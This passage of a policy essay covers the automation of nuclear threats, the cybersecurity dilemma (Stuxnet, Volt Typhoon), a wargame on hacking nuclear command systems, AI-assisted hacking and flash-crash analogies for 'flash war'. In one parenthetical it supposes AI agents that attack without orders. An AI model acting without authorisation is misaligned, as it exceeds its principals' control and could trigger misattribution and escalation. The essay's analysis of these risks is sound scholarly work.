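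A government could also announce such a system to get its way. In the essay *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call Dead Hand fundamentally defensive but worry that a similar machine could support aggression. Threats to use nuclear weapons to protect a conquest are hard to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal. A computer has no fear of death, and handing it the decision is an extreme case of what Fearon, in a 1997 article, called tying hands, which means creating a penalty for backing down. Fearon's model predicted that leaders who tie their hands do better on average but run a higher risk of war.

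Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British citizens and members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would give the order himself. In the other, he had announced that AI would launch the nuclear attack automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

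Each person in the two public samples read one version. The 117 members of Parliament read both, in random order, because splitting so small a group in half would have reduced precision. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) |
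| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear accident | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. Still, between 42 and 47 percent supported defying it, depending on the version. The second sample read a milder text, which left out a statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation did not make people in the first sample feel more threatened by Russia or more willing to spend on defense, perhaps because both were already high.

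The results for members of Parliament are hard to explain with the theory that prompted the experiment, which holds that automation works by making a threat more believable. The politicians found the automated threat no more believable but were still less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Either is possible, but Schwartz and Horowitz proposed both explanations after seeing the result. Seeing the two versions side by side may also have prompted some participants to treat the difference as important.

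The greatest limitation is the sentence about intelligence services. In a real crisis, a government would not know whether Putin had switched on such a system, whether he could switch it off, or whether it existed at all. He would have every reason to claim he had switched it on while keeping control himself. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the effect and leave the question for later research. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to an automated threat they know to be real, but the hardest part of making such a threat is convincing others that it is real.

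A system like this would also make it impossible to distinguish defense from offense. One country might program its computers to retaliate after nuclear explosions on its own soil, while another might program them to fire when enemy aircraft approach territory it has just seized. The two systems could have identical bunkers, sensors and rockets and differ only in software, which satellites cannot see. Writers such as Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own Dead Hand, have the first kind in mind, but Russia or China would have to take that on trust.

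### Confidence and risk

Horowitz thinks that, other things being equal, governments confident of their second strike will take fewer risks with AI. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more drawn to automation than the United States is.

Some of the record fits. The United States has the most secure submarines and has been cautious about automation. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because he liked having a "man in the loop" with nuclear weapons. Perimeter seems to fit as well. In 2022 North Korea passed a law calling for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangered its command system. The law does not say that a machine would launch the missiles. But North Korea made its threat public, while the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and such a threat is useful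 to a weak country only if others know about it.

Other cases fit Horowitz's claim less well. American presidents kept pre-delegation in place for decades after the first missile submarines went to sea in 1960, and the United States still keeps the option of launching on warning. Its leaders trusted the submarines but worried that an attack would prevent anyone from sending them orders. A government therefore needs confidence in its command system as well as its missiles, and Horowitz's claim is stronger if "second strike" covers both. The Soviet case is also an imperfect fit. If Surikov told the truth, a nervous government designed and approved a fully automatic trigger but then decided against it.

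Russia is the hardest case because it is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon across an ocean, even though it already has thousands of warheads and missile submarines. Horowitz calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat" and attributes its interest to weakness in conventional forces, which might lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Fear of American missile defenses could be another reason. Horowitz also suggests that dictators may like automation because they distrust their own officers. That would help explain Perimeter, but it is unrelated to whether a country's missiles could survive an attack.

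Only nine states have nuclear weapons and most of their procedures are secret, so nobody can test the claim properly. The reasoning can also become circular, because outsiders who see a government automating may conclude that it must have been insecure. China offers a fairer test, since its forces are changing now. If Horowitz is right, China should become less interested in launch on warning and automated decisions as it gains more warheads and quieter submarines. The Pentagon believes that China has so far been moving toward launch on warning while expanding its arsenal, though a new force may take years to make its owners feel safe.

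If the claim holds, better tracking software could make the country that owns it less safe. An American system that could follow Chinese launchers would give Chinese leaders a reason to make launch decisions faster or hand some of them to machines. The United States would then face a greater risk of an accidental launch, and it might not know, because a change in launch procedures is much harder to see than a new missile.

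## Intrusions into foreign computer networks

A government that wants to learn about a rival's software or launch procedures can pay an insider like John Walker, or it can break into the rival's computers. Once inside, its hackers can usually do damage as well as read files, and a victim who finds them has to guess which they came to do.

Ben Buchanan, a political scientist who later advised the Biden White House on artificial intelligence, called this problem the cybersecurity dilemma, a form of the security dilemma in which an intrusion made for defense looks like preparation for attack. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), he argues that two nations that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

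### Why states break in early

Buchanan's argument starts with the time it takes to prepare a cyberattack. Officers can aim a missile at a new target in minutes, but hackers have to find a way into a particular network, learn how it works and write code that fits it. The Russian hackers who cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. A government that might want to launch such an attack in a war therefore has to break into networks during peacetime, often in countries it will never fight.

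States also break into foreign networks to defend their own. A network's alarms detect an attack only once it has reached the network, but someone watching the attackers' computers can see it coming. In 2014, according to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, Dutch intelligence officers got into the network of a Russian hacking group and into a security camera near its office. They saw the group attack the U.S. State Department and warned the Americans.

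The victim cannot easily tell these purposes apart. An administrator's password lets an intruder copy or delete files, and spies and saboteurs both start by mapping the network. If the Russians had discovered the Dutch officers in their system, they could not have known that the officers were only keeping watch. A victim that fears the worst hides its own hackers better and spies harder in return, which alarms the other side. A review of Buchanan's book in Lawfare, an online journal on national security law, described the result as a cycle in which states break into foreign networks whenever they can and treat intrusions into their own as threats.

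### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 the United States was moving forces to the Persian Gulf for possible air strikes on Iraq, which had obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors. That month the Air Force detected a string of break-ins to military computers. The intruders exploited a known flaw in the Solaris operating system, so investigators named the case Solar Sunrise. The targets included unclassified systems that a deployment would depend on, and some of the connections ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Saddam Hussein's government. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called it the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

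Within weeks, investigators traced the break-ins to two 16-year-olds in California and an 18-year-old in Israel who had been coaching them.

Suspecting Iraq was reasonable because it had a motive and the timing fit. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), the nuclear policy analyst James Acton listed three ways a nuclear-armed state might wrongly conclude that an opponent was launching a cyberattack on its nuclear forces. It might mistake spying for an attack, malware might spread accidentally from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones, or it might blame its opponent for the work of a third party, as American officials nearly did in 1998. Those officials had weeks to identify the intruders, and the break-ins did not threaten American nuclear weapons. A government that found intruders in its launch system during a war would have to decide much faster.

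The Pentagon set up its first cyber command that year, partly because of Solar Sunrise. It had about two dozen defenders, including Jason Healey, who later worked with Jervis to apply Jervis's theory to computers. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) asked when hacking makes war more or less likely.

### Stuxnet and Iran's reply

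Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel built, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant spin at damaging speeds while the control room's screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The attack depended on earlier spying. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the attackers had first planted a program to map the plant's controls and send back the results, which took months. An Iranian engineer who found that program would have seen only spying software, but would have been right to fear sabotage.

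Before Stuxnet, Iran's hackers had focused almost entirely on dissidents, according to Healey and Jervis. Afterwards Iran raced to build up its cyber forces. In 2012 a virus erased data on about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and Iranian hackers began flooding American banks' websites with traffic. A 2013 internal memo from the US National Security Agency (NSA), later published by *The Intercept*, described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program.

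Stuxnet was probably one of several reasons Iran built up its hacking forces. Protests after the 2009 election had already persuaded its leaders to take the internet more seriously, and in 2012 Western sanctions were cutting off its banks and oil sales. Iran responded with cyberattacks rather than missiles, and Stuxnet may have helped delay an Israeli air strike that would have killed people.

### Defend forward

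For two decades the American military thought about cyber conflict much as it thought about nuclear weapons, expecting fear of American capabilities to keep the peace. In 2018 Cyber Command adopted a different doctrine, "defend forward," which means disrupting hackers on foreign networks before they reach American ones. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, described this as a change from a "response force" to a "persistence force."

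The doctrine's supporters expect that constant pressure will make rivals spend more on defense, and that both sides will learn from repeated encounters which actions are acceptable. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, American operators cut off internet access at the Russian company that had spread propaganda on American social media. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had also placed code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning.

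The doctrine turns Buchanan's description of how states behave into official policy. Americans see it as a reply to years of Russian, Chinese and Iranian hacking. Those governments think the United States started the contest by building a huge early lead in electronic spying, and Healey and Jervis thought Americans forgot too easily that their country "was a predator long before it was prey." According to American intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records that year that embarrassed him.

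Forward defense makes cyberspace calmer if rivals respond by backing off, and more dangerous if they take it as a challenge. Chinese hackers did not back off after the United States adopted the doctrine in 2018, as Volt Typhoon shows, but nobody knows what they would have done under the old one.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group's intrusions began in mid-2021 and affected organizations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with air and naval bases that the United States would need in a war over Taiwan. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

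By February 2024 the American government was more certain. CISA (2024), its cybersecurity agency, and other agencies judged with high confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to move from office networks to the equipment that runs pumps, switches and other machinery, and to disrupt it. They thought so partly because the group's choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* reports that they spent nearly a year in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and took data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

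The choice of target can help distinguish sabotage from spying when the method of intrusion does not. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that an unknown intruder is preparing sabotage and not just spying. If they find the intruder in a defense ministry's email, which would interest spies and saboteurs equally, the estimate stays at 30 percent. If they find it in a town's water system, which a saboteur might choose half the time but a spy only one time in 20, the estimate rises to about 81 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why analysts found an intrusion into a small utility more alarming than one into a ministry.

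China denies any involvement, according to the news site The Record. In 2024 a Chinese state cybersecurity center argued that American agencies had invented the story to win money from Congress. The denial became harder to believe in April 2025, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the hacking to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an admission and a warning. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps the country's standard time, on which power grids and banks rely.

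The latest findings suggest that exposure did not stop Volt Typhoon. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used to disguise its traffic. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), the group had already begun building a replacement, which researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen call Silent Train, and used it more after the FBI's operation.

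Lumen's Michael Horka told McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that each of the hackers' sessions took a new path through up to six virtual networks and hacked devices. The hackers could build a new chain in less than two minutes, according to Horka in The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). They used zero-days, flaws not yet known to the software's makers, in the programs that administrators use to manage whole networks, so one break-in could give them control of many machines.

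Most of the targets were government bodies, defense contractors and universities with defense ties, and many were in Hawaii, California and Texas. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected. Lumen cautioned that it had not seen everything the group did. Defense contractors and universities are classic espionage targets, so the newer evidence is more mixed than the focus on water and power companies suggests.

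In August 2026 federal authorities disrupted another China-backed operation, a yearslong campaign against key industries and federal agencies, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (Blaze Media, 2026) reports that prosecutors say the hackers' employer sold its services to both China's Ministry of State Security and its army. If spies and soldiers buy from the same supplier, defenders can learn little from its methods about who will use the access.

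Even if the American account is right, China's aims remain unclear, because it would want to slow American forces whether it planned to seize Taiwan or feared an American attack. The United States has prepared similar options. In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that American hackers had prepared a plan, code-named Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear talks failed and war followed. The United States never carried out the plan.

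### Whether this is an arms race

The Pentagon's central cyber force grew from no one in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, by Healey and Jervis's count. Between 1998 and 2018 it doubled about every two and a half years. China, Iran, Britain, France and others also created cyber commands, and incidents became more serious. In 2008 Chinese hackers copied files from both American presidential campaigns and kept them secret. In 2016 Russian hackers used equally ordinary methods but released what they stole.

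The world also became much more dependent on computers in those years, so some of the growth would have happened without rivalry. Healey and Jervis replied that attacks became more aggressive even when the technology was old. They also said that officials on each side repeatedly cited the other's boldness as their reason for expanding, which is McNamara's pattern of action and reaction.

Hacking differs from the missile race in other ways. Nobody can count a rival's exploits, the tools or methods that take advantage of a flaw. An exploit may become useless as soon as someone repairs the flaw, while a missile in a silo lasts for decades. Adding hackers also does not protect a country against a rival's hackers the way adding missiles helped a force survive a first strike. The competition is over people, access and secrets, so there would be nothing to count under a treaty like SALT I.

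Another article in Lawfare argued that the main powers' reliance on cyber offense has produced a classic security-dilemma spiral. But not all the motives it listed are defensive. Russia wants to destabilize the West, China wants to steal technology, and the United States wants to keep its lead. Schweller's objection applies, because part of this competition would continue even if no country feared the others.

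### Why hacking has not led to war

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone. Donald Trump approved air strikes and then called them off at the last minute, worried that they might kill about 150 people. He approved a cyberattack on Iranian computers instead, and Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis use this case to show how hacking can act as a pressure valve, giving leaders a way to respond without killing anyone.

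Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied incidents between rival states and found that governments usually responded only to minor incidents, and did so with similarly minor ones. No state is publicly known to have bombed another state in response to hacking. In 2019, Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers, but Hamas is not a state, and Israel had warned the people inside to leave.

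Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, in *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), traced American relations with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea through several sets of incidents. They found little support in the Chinese and Russian cases for the idea that espionage creates security dilemmas or causes escalation. This finding directly challenges Buchanan's argument, which requires victims to be alarmed enough to react. Governments have lived with spies for centuries and may treat most hacking the same way.

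Surveys suggest that the public is also less willing to retaliate against cyberattacks than against other attacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans, recruited online, how the country should respond to an attack on its infrastructure (Good Authority). Each person read about a cyberattack, a conventional air attack or a nuclear attack of varying severity. When the attack killed thousands, 42 percent supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, 55 percent in response to a conventional attack and 62 percent in response to a nuclear one. In another survey of 800 people, 52 percent chose to de-escalate a cyber crisis and 18 percent preferred to escalate with offensive cyber operations, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018).

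The Kreps and Schneider result is only partly reassuring. More than two in five respondents would still bomb a country over a deadly cyberattack, and none of them had lived through one. Healey and Jervis also pointed out that the public's restraint could tempt an attacker to launch a surprise cyberattack, if the attacker expects Americans to shrug it off.

Healey and Jervis accepted that hacking had relieved pressure between rivals since 1991, but thought this was largely because major powers had been at peace. They expected the effect to reverse in a severe crisis. A government that believed war was coming would want to use its access to a rival's networks before the rival found and closed it, and each side would know that the other was thinking the same way. They called cyberspace "quintuply dangerous" because it adds three conditions to the two in Jervis's doubly dangerous world: the large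 number of participants, the constant, secret use of cyber weapons, and a complexity that even experts do not fully understand.

The historical record cannot settle this question because, as of the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022), no two nuclear-armed peers had used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham studied how a crisis between the United States and China might unfold and concluded, in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed." One wartime case supports Healey and Jervis on timing. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe about an hour before Russian troops invaded in February 2022. Their access did not cause the war, but it was most valuable at the start.

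### Exploits against nuclear command and control

Hacking would be most dangerous if it could stop a country from launching its nuclear weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people might behave in that case. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and laboratories in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and took over a disputed region. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

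The researchers randomly assigned what each team was told. They told some teams that they had an exploit with a high chance of cutting off the neighbor's ability to launch, some that the neighbor had the same exploit against them, some both, and some neither.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used its exploit in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
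|---|---|---|---|
| It has an exploit, and its own system is safe | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides have an exploit | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only the neighbor has an exploit | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither side has an exploit | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Teams whose command systems were vulnerable became more cautious, and some players explained that they were no longer sure their own weapons would work. Many scholars had feared that a government in this position would launch early, before it lost the chance. The formula given earlier supports this fear, since vulnerability makes being struck first worse. The danger came instead from the teams that had the exploit, because, in terms of the formula, it lowered the losses they expected from a first strike. Of the 43 teams that planned counterforce attacks in the second scenario, 39 included the exploit, and 19 of those combined it with attacks by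 other means.

If the four groups were of similar size, only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. If having an exploit made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is perhaps six teams against three, which could easily be luck.

The players were also overconfident. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, including the uncertainties, but players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the neighbor's. In the second scenario, more than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

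The vulnerable teams were cautious about launching, but some gave junior commanders authority to launch or automated the decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbor attacked the command system, even if the neighbor had not used nuclear weapons. That order is more dangerous than the rule Soviet engineers built into Perimeter, which required nuclear explosions before a launch.

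Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave players an exploit that was probably far better than any real government has, to see whether even a very powerful one would matter. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stressed how hard it is to get into nuclear command systems remotely. The teams also wrote plans without an opponent who could respond, and only 16 percent of the players called themselves nuclear experts. In the best-known real case, the United States tried to sabotage North Korean missile tests by hacking. According to the Cato Institute, this neither stopped the missile program nor caused escalation.

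Secrecy makes the problem worse. A country can parade its missiles to deter a rival, but if it reveals an exploit, the rival will repair the flaw. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay pointed out that the victim therefore enters a crisis believing that its weapons work, while the attacker believes that they do not. Both may stand firm when one would have backed down had it known the truth.

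In later work, Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argued that the design of the command network determines much of the risk. If an intruder has a 50 percent chance of disabling any one communications hub, a system that depends on a single hub fails half the time, but one that can work through any of four independent hubs fails only one time in 16. Efficient, centralized networks are therefore tempting targets. Four hubs offer less protection if they all run the same software, because one flaw could disable them all. In an interview with the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Schneider also warned about surveillance networks that are becoming entangled with artificial intelligence. A network that combines satellites, drones and AI for conventional war may also carry nuclear warning, and an intruder targeting only the conventional functions could damage the warning system.

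### Artificial intelligence and the cyber balance

AI has reduced the human labor that hacking requires. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found hackers using Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies, and concluded that the Chinese state was behind them. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said the hackers got into a small number of the targets. According to Blaze Media, Google reported in 2026 that a China-linked group was running AI tools inside networks it had already entered, which reduced the outside traffic that might have exposed it.

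The tools have also reached people with far fewer resources. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in hackers using AI. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. If that is right, AI has so far mainly lowered the cost of breaking into poorly defended networks. This still matters for the security dilemma, because a government that faces more intruders of every sort is more likely to blame a rival for something criminals or teenagers did. (AI agents that attack without orders add another possible culprit.)

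Defenders can use the same abilities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems searched real software for flaws that the organizers had planted. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

A stronger method is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program cannot fail in certain ways. Writing these proofs used to be extremely slow, and the proof for one small operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic (2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Some of these proofs cover only inputs up to a certain size,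 and none protects against a stolen password.

In Jervis's terms, a proof that software lacks certain flaws is like a fortress. It protects the people who use the software and threatens nobody, and anyone can check it. A program that searches for flaws is more like a navy, since a government can use the program's findings to repair its own networks or to break into others'. AI will do most to ease the cybersecurity dilemma if it makes repairs and proofs easy enough that governments feel less need to break into rivals' networks to watch them.

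Attackers probably have the advantage for now, because they can use a new tool the day they get it, while defenders have to install security updates on millions of machines. Volt Typhoon often logs in with stolen passwords and uses software already on the network, and many of the routers the FBI cleaned up in 2023 were so old that their makers no longer issued updates. The AI-written proofs would have done little to prevent either problem.

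Faster repairs would also change the incentives in a crisis. If a secret exploit has a 5 percent chance each month of becoming useless, it has a 54 percent chance of still working after a year. At 20 percent a month, that chance falls to about 7 percent. Over several years, faster repairs would make hoarding exploits for a future war less worthwhile and give rivals less to fear. But a leader who already expects war, and whose access may be gone by next month, has a stronger reason to use it at once. That pressure would be weaker if AI also let hackers replace a lost exploit within days, because the leader would have less to lose by waiting.

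## Automated systems that react to each other at machine speed

A leader who must use an exploit this month or lose it still gets to decide, but militaries are also building systems that act at machine speed, too fast for people to review each step. There is little public evidence of how two rivals' systems would interact in a crisis, so writers on the subject often start with the stock market, where automated systems have competed for years and regulators can examine every trade.

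### Twenty minutes on May 6, 2010

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the two agencies that oversee American financial markets, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

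Investors were already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece. Offers to buy the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had dropped by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. It used a program that aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using people as well as programs that took price into account.

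Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much. They soon resold the contracts, mostly to one another, which raised the trading volume. The fund's program set its selling rate according to volume, so it sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
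| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell off about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up; the E-Mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
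| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders accounted for about 27,000 of the roughly 55,000 E-Mini contracts traded, or 49 percent. The fund's program was set to sell 9 percent of trading volume, so this trading called for nearly 5,000 more contracts of selling. Volume was by then almost useless as a measure of demand, but it was the only information the program used.

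The exchange's computers paused trading automatically, as they do when filling the waiting orders would move the price too far (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*). During a pause, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then sets the restart price. After five seconds there were more buyers and fewer sellers. The fund's program then sold about 40,000 contracts, more than half its total, while prices were rising. One crash cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, because prices had also fallen far enough to look cheap. But the market could absorb the fund's selling once other traders had stopped reacting to one another.

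Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Trading firms had set their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, and some firms then stayed out because they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. So few buyers remained that some shares sold for a penny. Others sold for $100,000. That evening the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades. Each firm's cutoff was sensible, but firms that stopped on their own left the market with fewer buyers, whereas the exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together.

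The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. The firms that normally stand between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not absorb the 75,000 that one trader's program was selling.

### From flash crash to flash war

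Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war," a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. He pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading when market prices move too quickly.

Soon after the crash, in June 2010, the SEC extended those breakers with a rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes on every American exchange if its price has moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The rule works because every trader has to use an exchange, and the exchange can stop all of them without their consent. The exchange can also see every order and reverse a bad trade afterwards, but an attack that sinks a ship can't be undone.

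Markets also correct themselves, because when a price falls too far, somebody can make money by buying. But in a battle, an army that sees its enemy's systems misfiring has reason to make them misfire more. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre noted that everyone involved in running a nuclear power plant wants it to be safe, but a military system has opponents who will hack it, feed it false data or exploit its predictable habits.

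The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* suggests that treaties should require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker. It would track a measure of escalation, such as the number of fighters, fronts and types of weapon involved. If the measure rose too fast, offensive systems on both sides would pause or scale back, while reconnaissance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

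They admit that such a pause could favor an aggressor. A country that had just landed troops on an island would want a pause, while the defender would want to fight on. They answer that defenders could have some freedom to respond and that losing a skirmish is better than a wider war. The defender may not agree, especially if the island is its own territory. Each government would also have to trust that the other's breaker was switched on, which inspectors would find much harder to check than the number of missile silos.

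### What armies use now

The AI systems that governments have acknowledged mostly help people find targets. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses software to pick out possible targets in large amounts of battlefield data. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that NATO now uses the project's current version, the Maven Smart System. Ukraine combined commercial satellite images with secret intelligence to aim long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems draw on satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications.

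In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran (*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, The Straits Times). Chen has an interest in making American forces sound formidable, and "AI-directed" may mean only that software suggested targets for officers to approve. But his beliefs matter even if they are wrong, as the generals' beliefs about attack did in 1914, because China will arm against the American military its leaders think they face.

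Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that both sides in Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but that people still flew most of them by remote control and the drones hardly cooperated. Radio jamming gives both armies a reason to build drones that steer themselves, since these still work after losing contact with their operators. Scharre expects swarms that coordinate their own attacks, but thinks it may take several decades before battles move too fast for people to control.

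The United States is organizing for this kind of war. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes plans to bring the military's drone efforts under one command, which should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo.

Speed could turn a small clash into a war in four ways. Governments may give machines authority to keep up with a rival, and rival systems may interact in ways nobody planned. Leaders may have no time to explain their actions or interpret the other side's. Fear of losing a conventional war quickly may also push a government toward riskier nuclear postures. Horowitz sees clear risks in bringing AI into nuclear systems but also gives counterarguments that bear on each of these four concerns.

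### Keeping up with a faster rival

Warships have carried air defenses with an automatic mode since the 1980s because an officer may not have time to approve every shot. If several missiles appear 30 kilometers away, flying at 900 meters a second, the crew has 33 seconds to respond. If an officer needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot, the ship can answer at most three missiles. Once the crew turns on the automatic mode, the system can fire without waiting for approval.

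The same reasoning could spread to other decisions. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse decisions but make them faster. Both sides might prefer to keep people in charge, but each might still automate for fear of being slower than the other. In Jervis's terms this is a stag hunt, in which suspicion alone is enough to prevent cooperation. That suspicion is hard to remove because neither side can see how much autonomy the other's weapons have.

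Horowitz counters, as he does on early warning, that militaries want weapons that work and dislike giving up control. American forces' record with the Patriot, a system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, only partly supports this. On March 24, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. According to CNAS, the software had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft had failed, and the operator approved the shot. An Army investigation later criticized the Patriot units for "trusting the system without question."

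The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Nine days later a battery's screen showed an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from other radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready. It was still in automatic mode, so it fired an interceptor, which hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The operator either did not know about the setting or had forgotten it.

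Patriots fired on 11 occasions in that war, and these two made up 18 percent of them. But friendly aircraft may have appeared on Patriot radars millions of times. If the true figure was two million, the system killed friendly crews in about one encounter in a million. Thorough testing could miss a failure that rare, but it might still happen twice in a few weeks of war.

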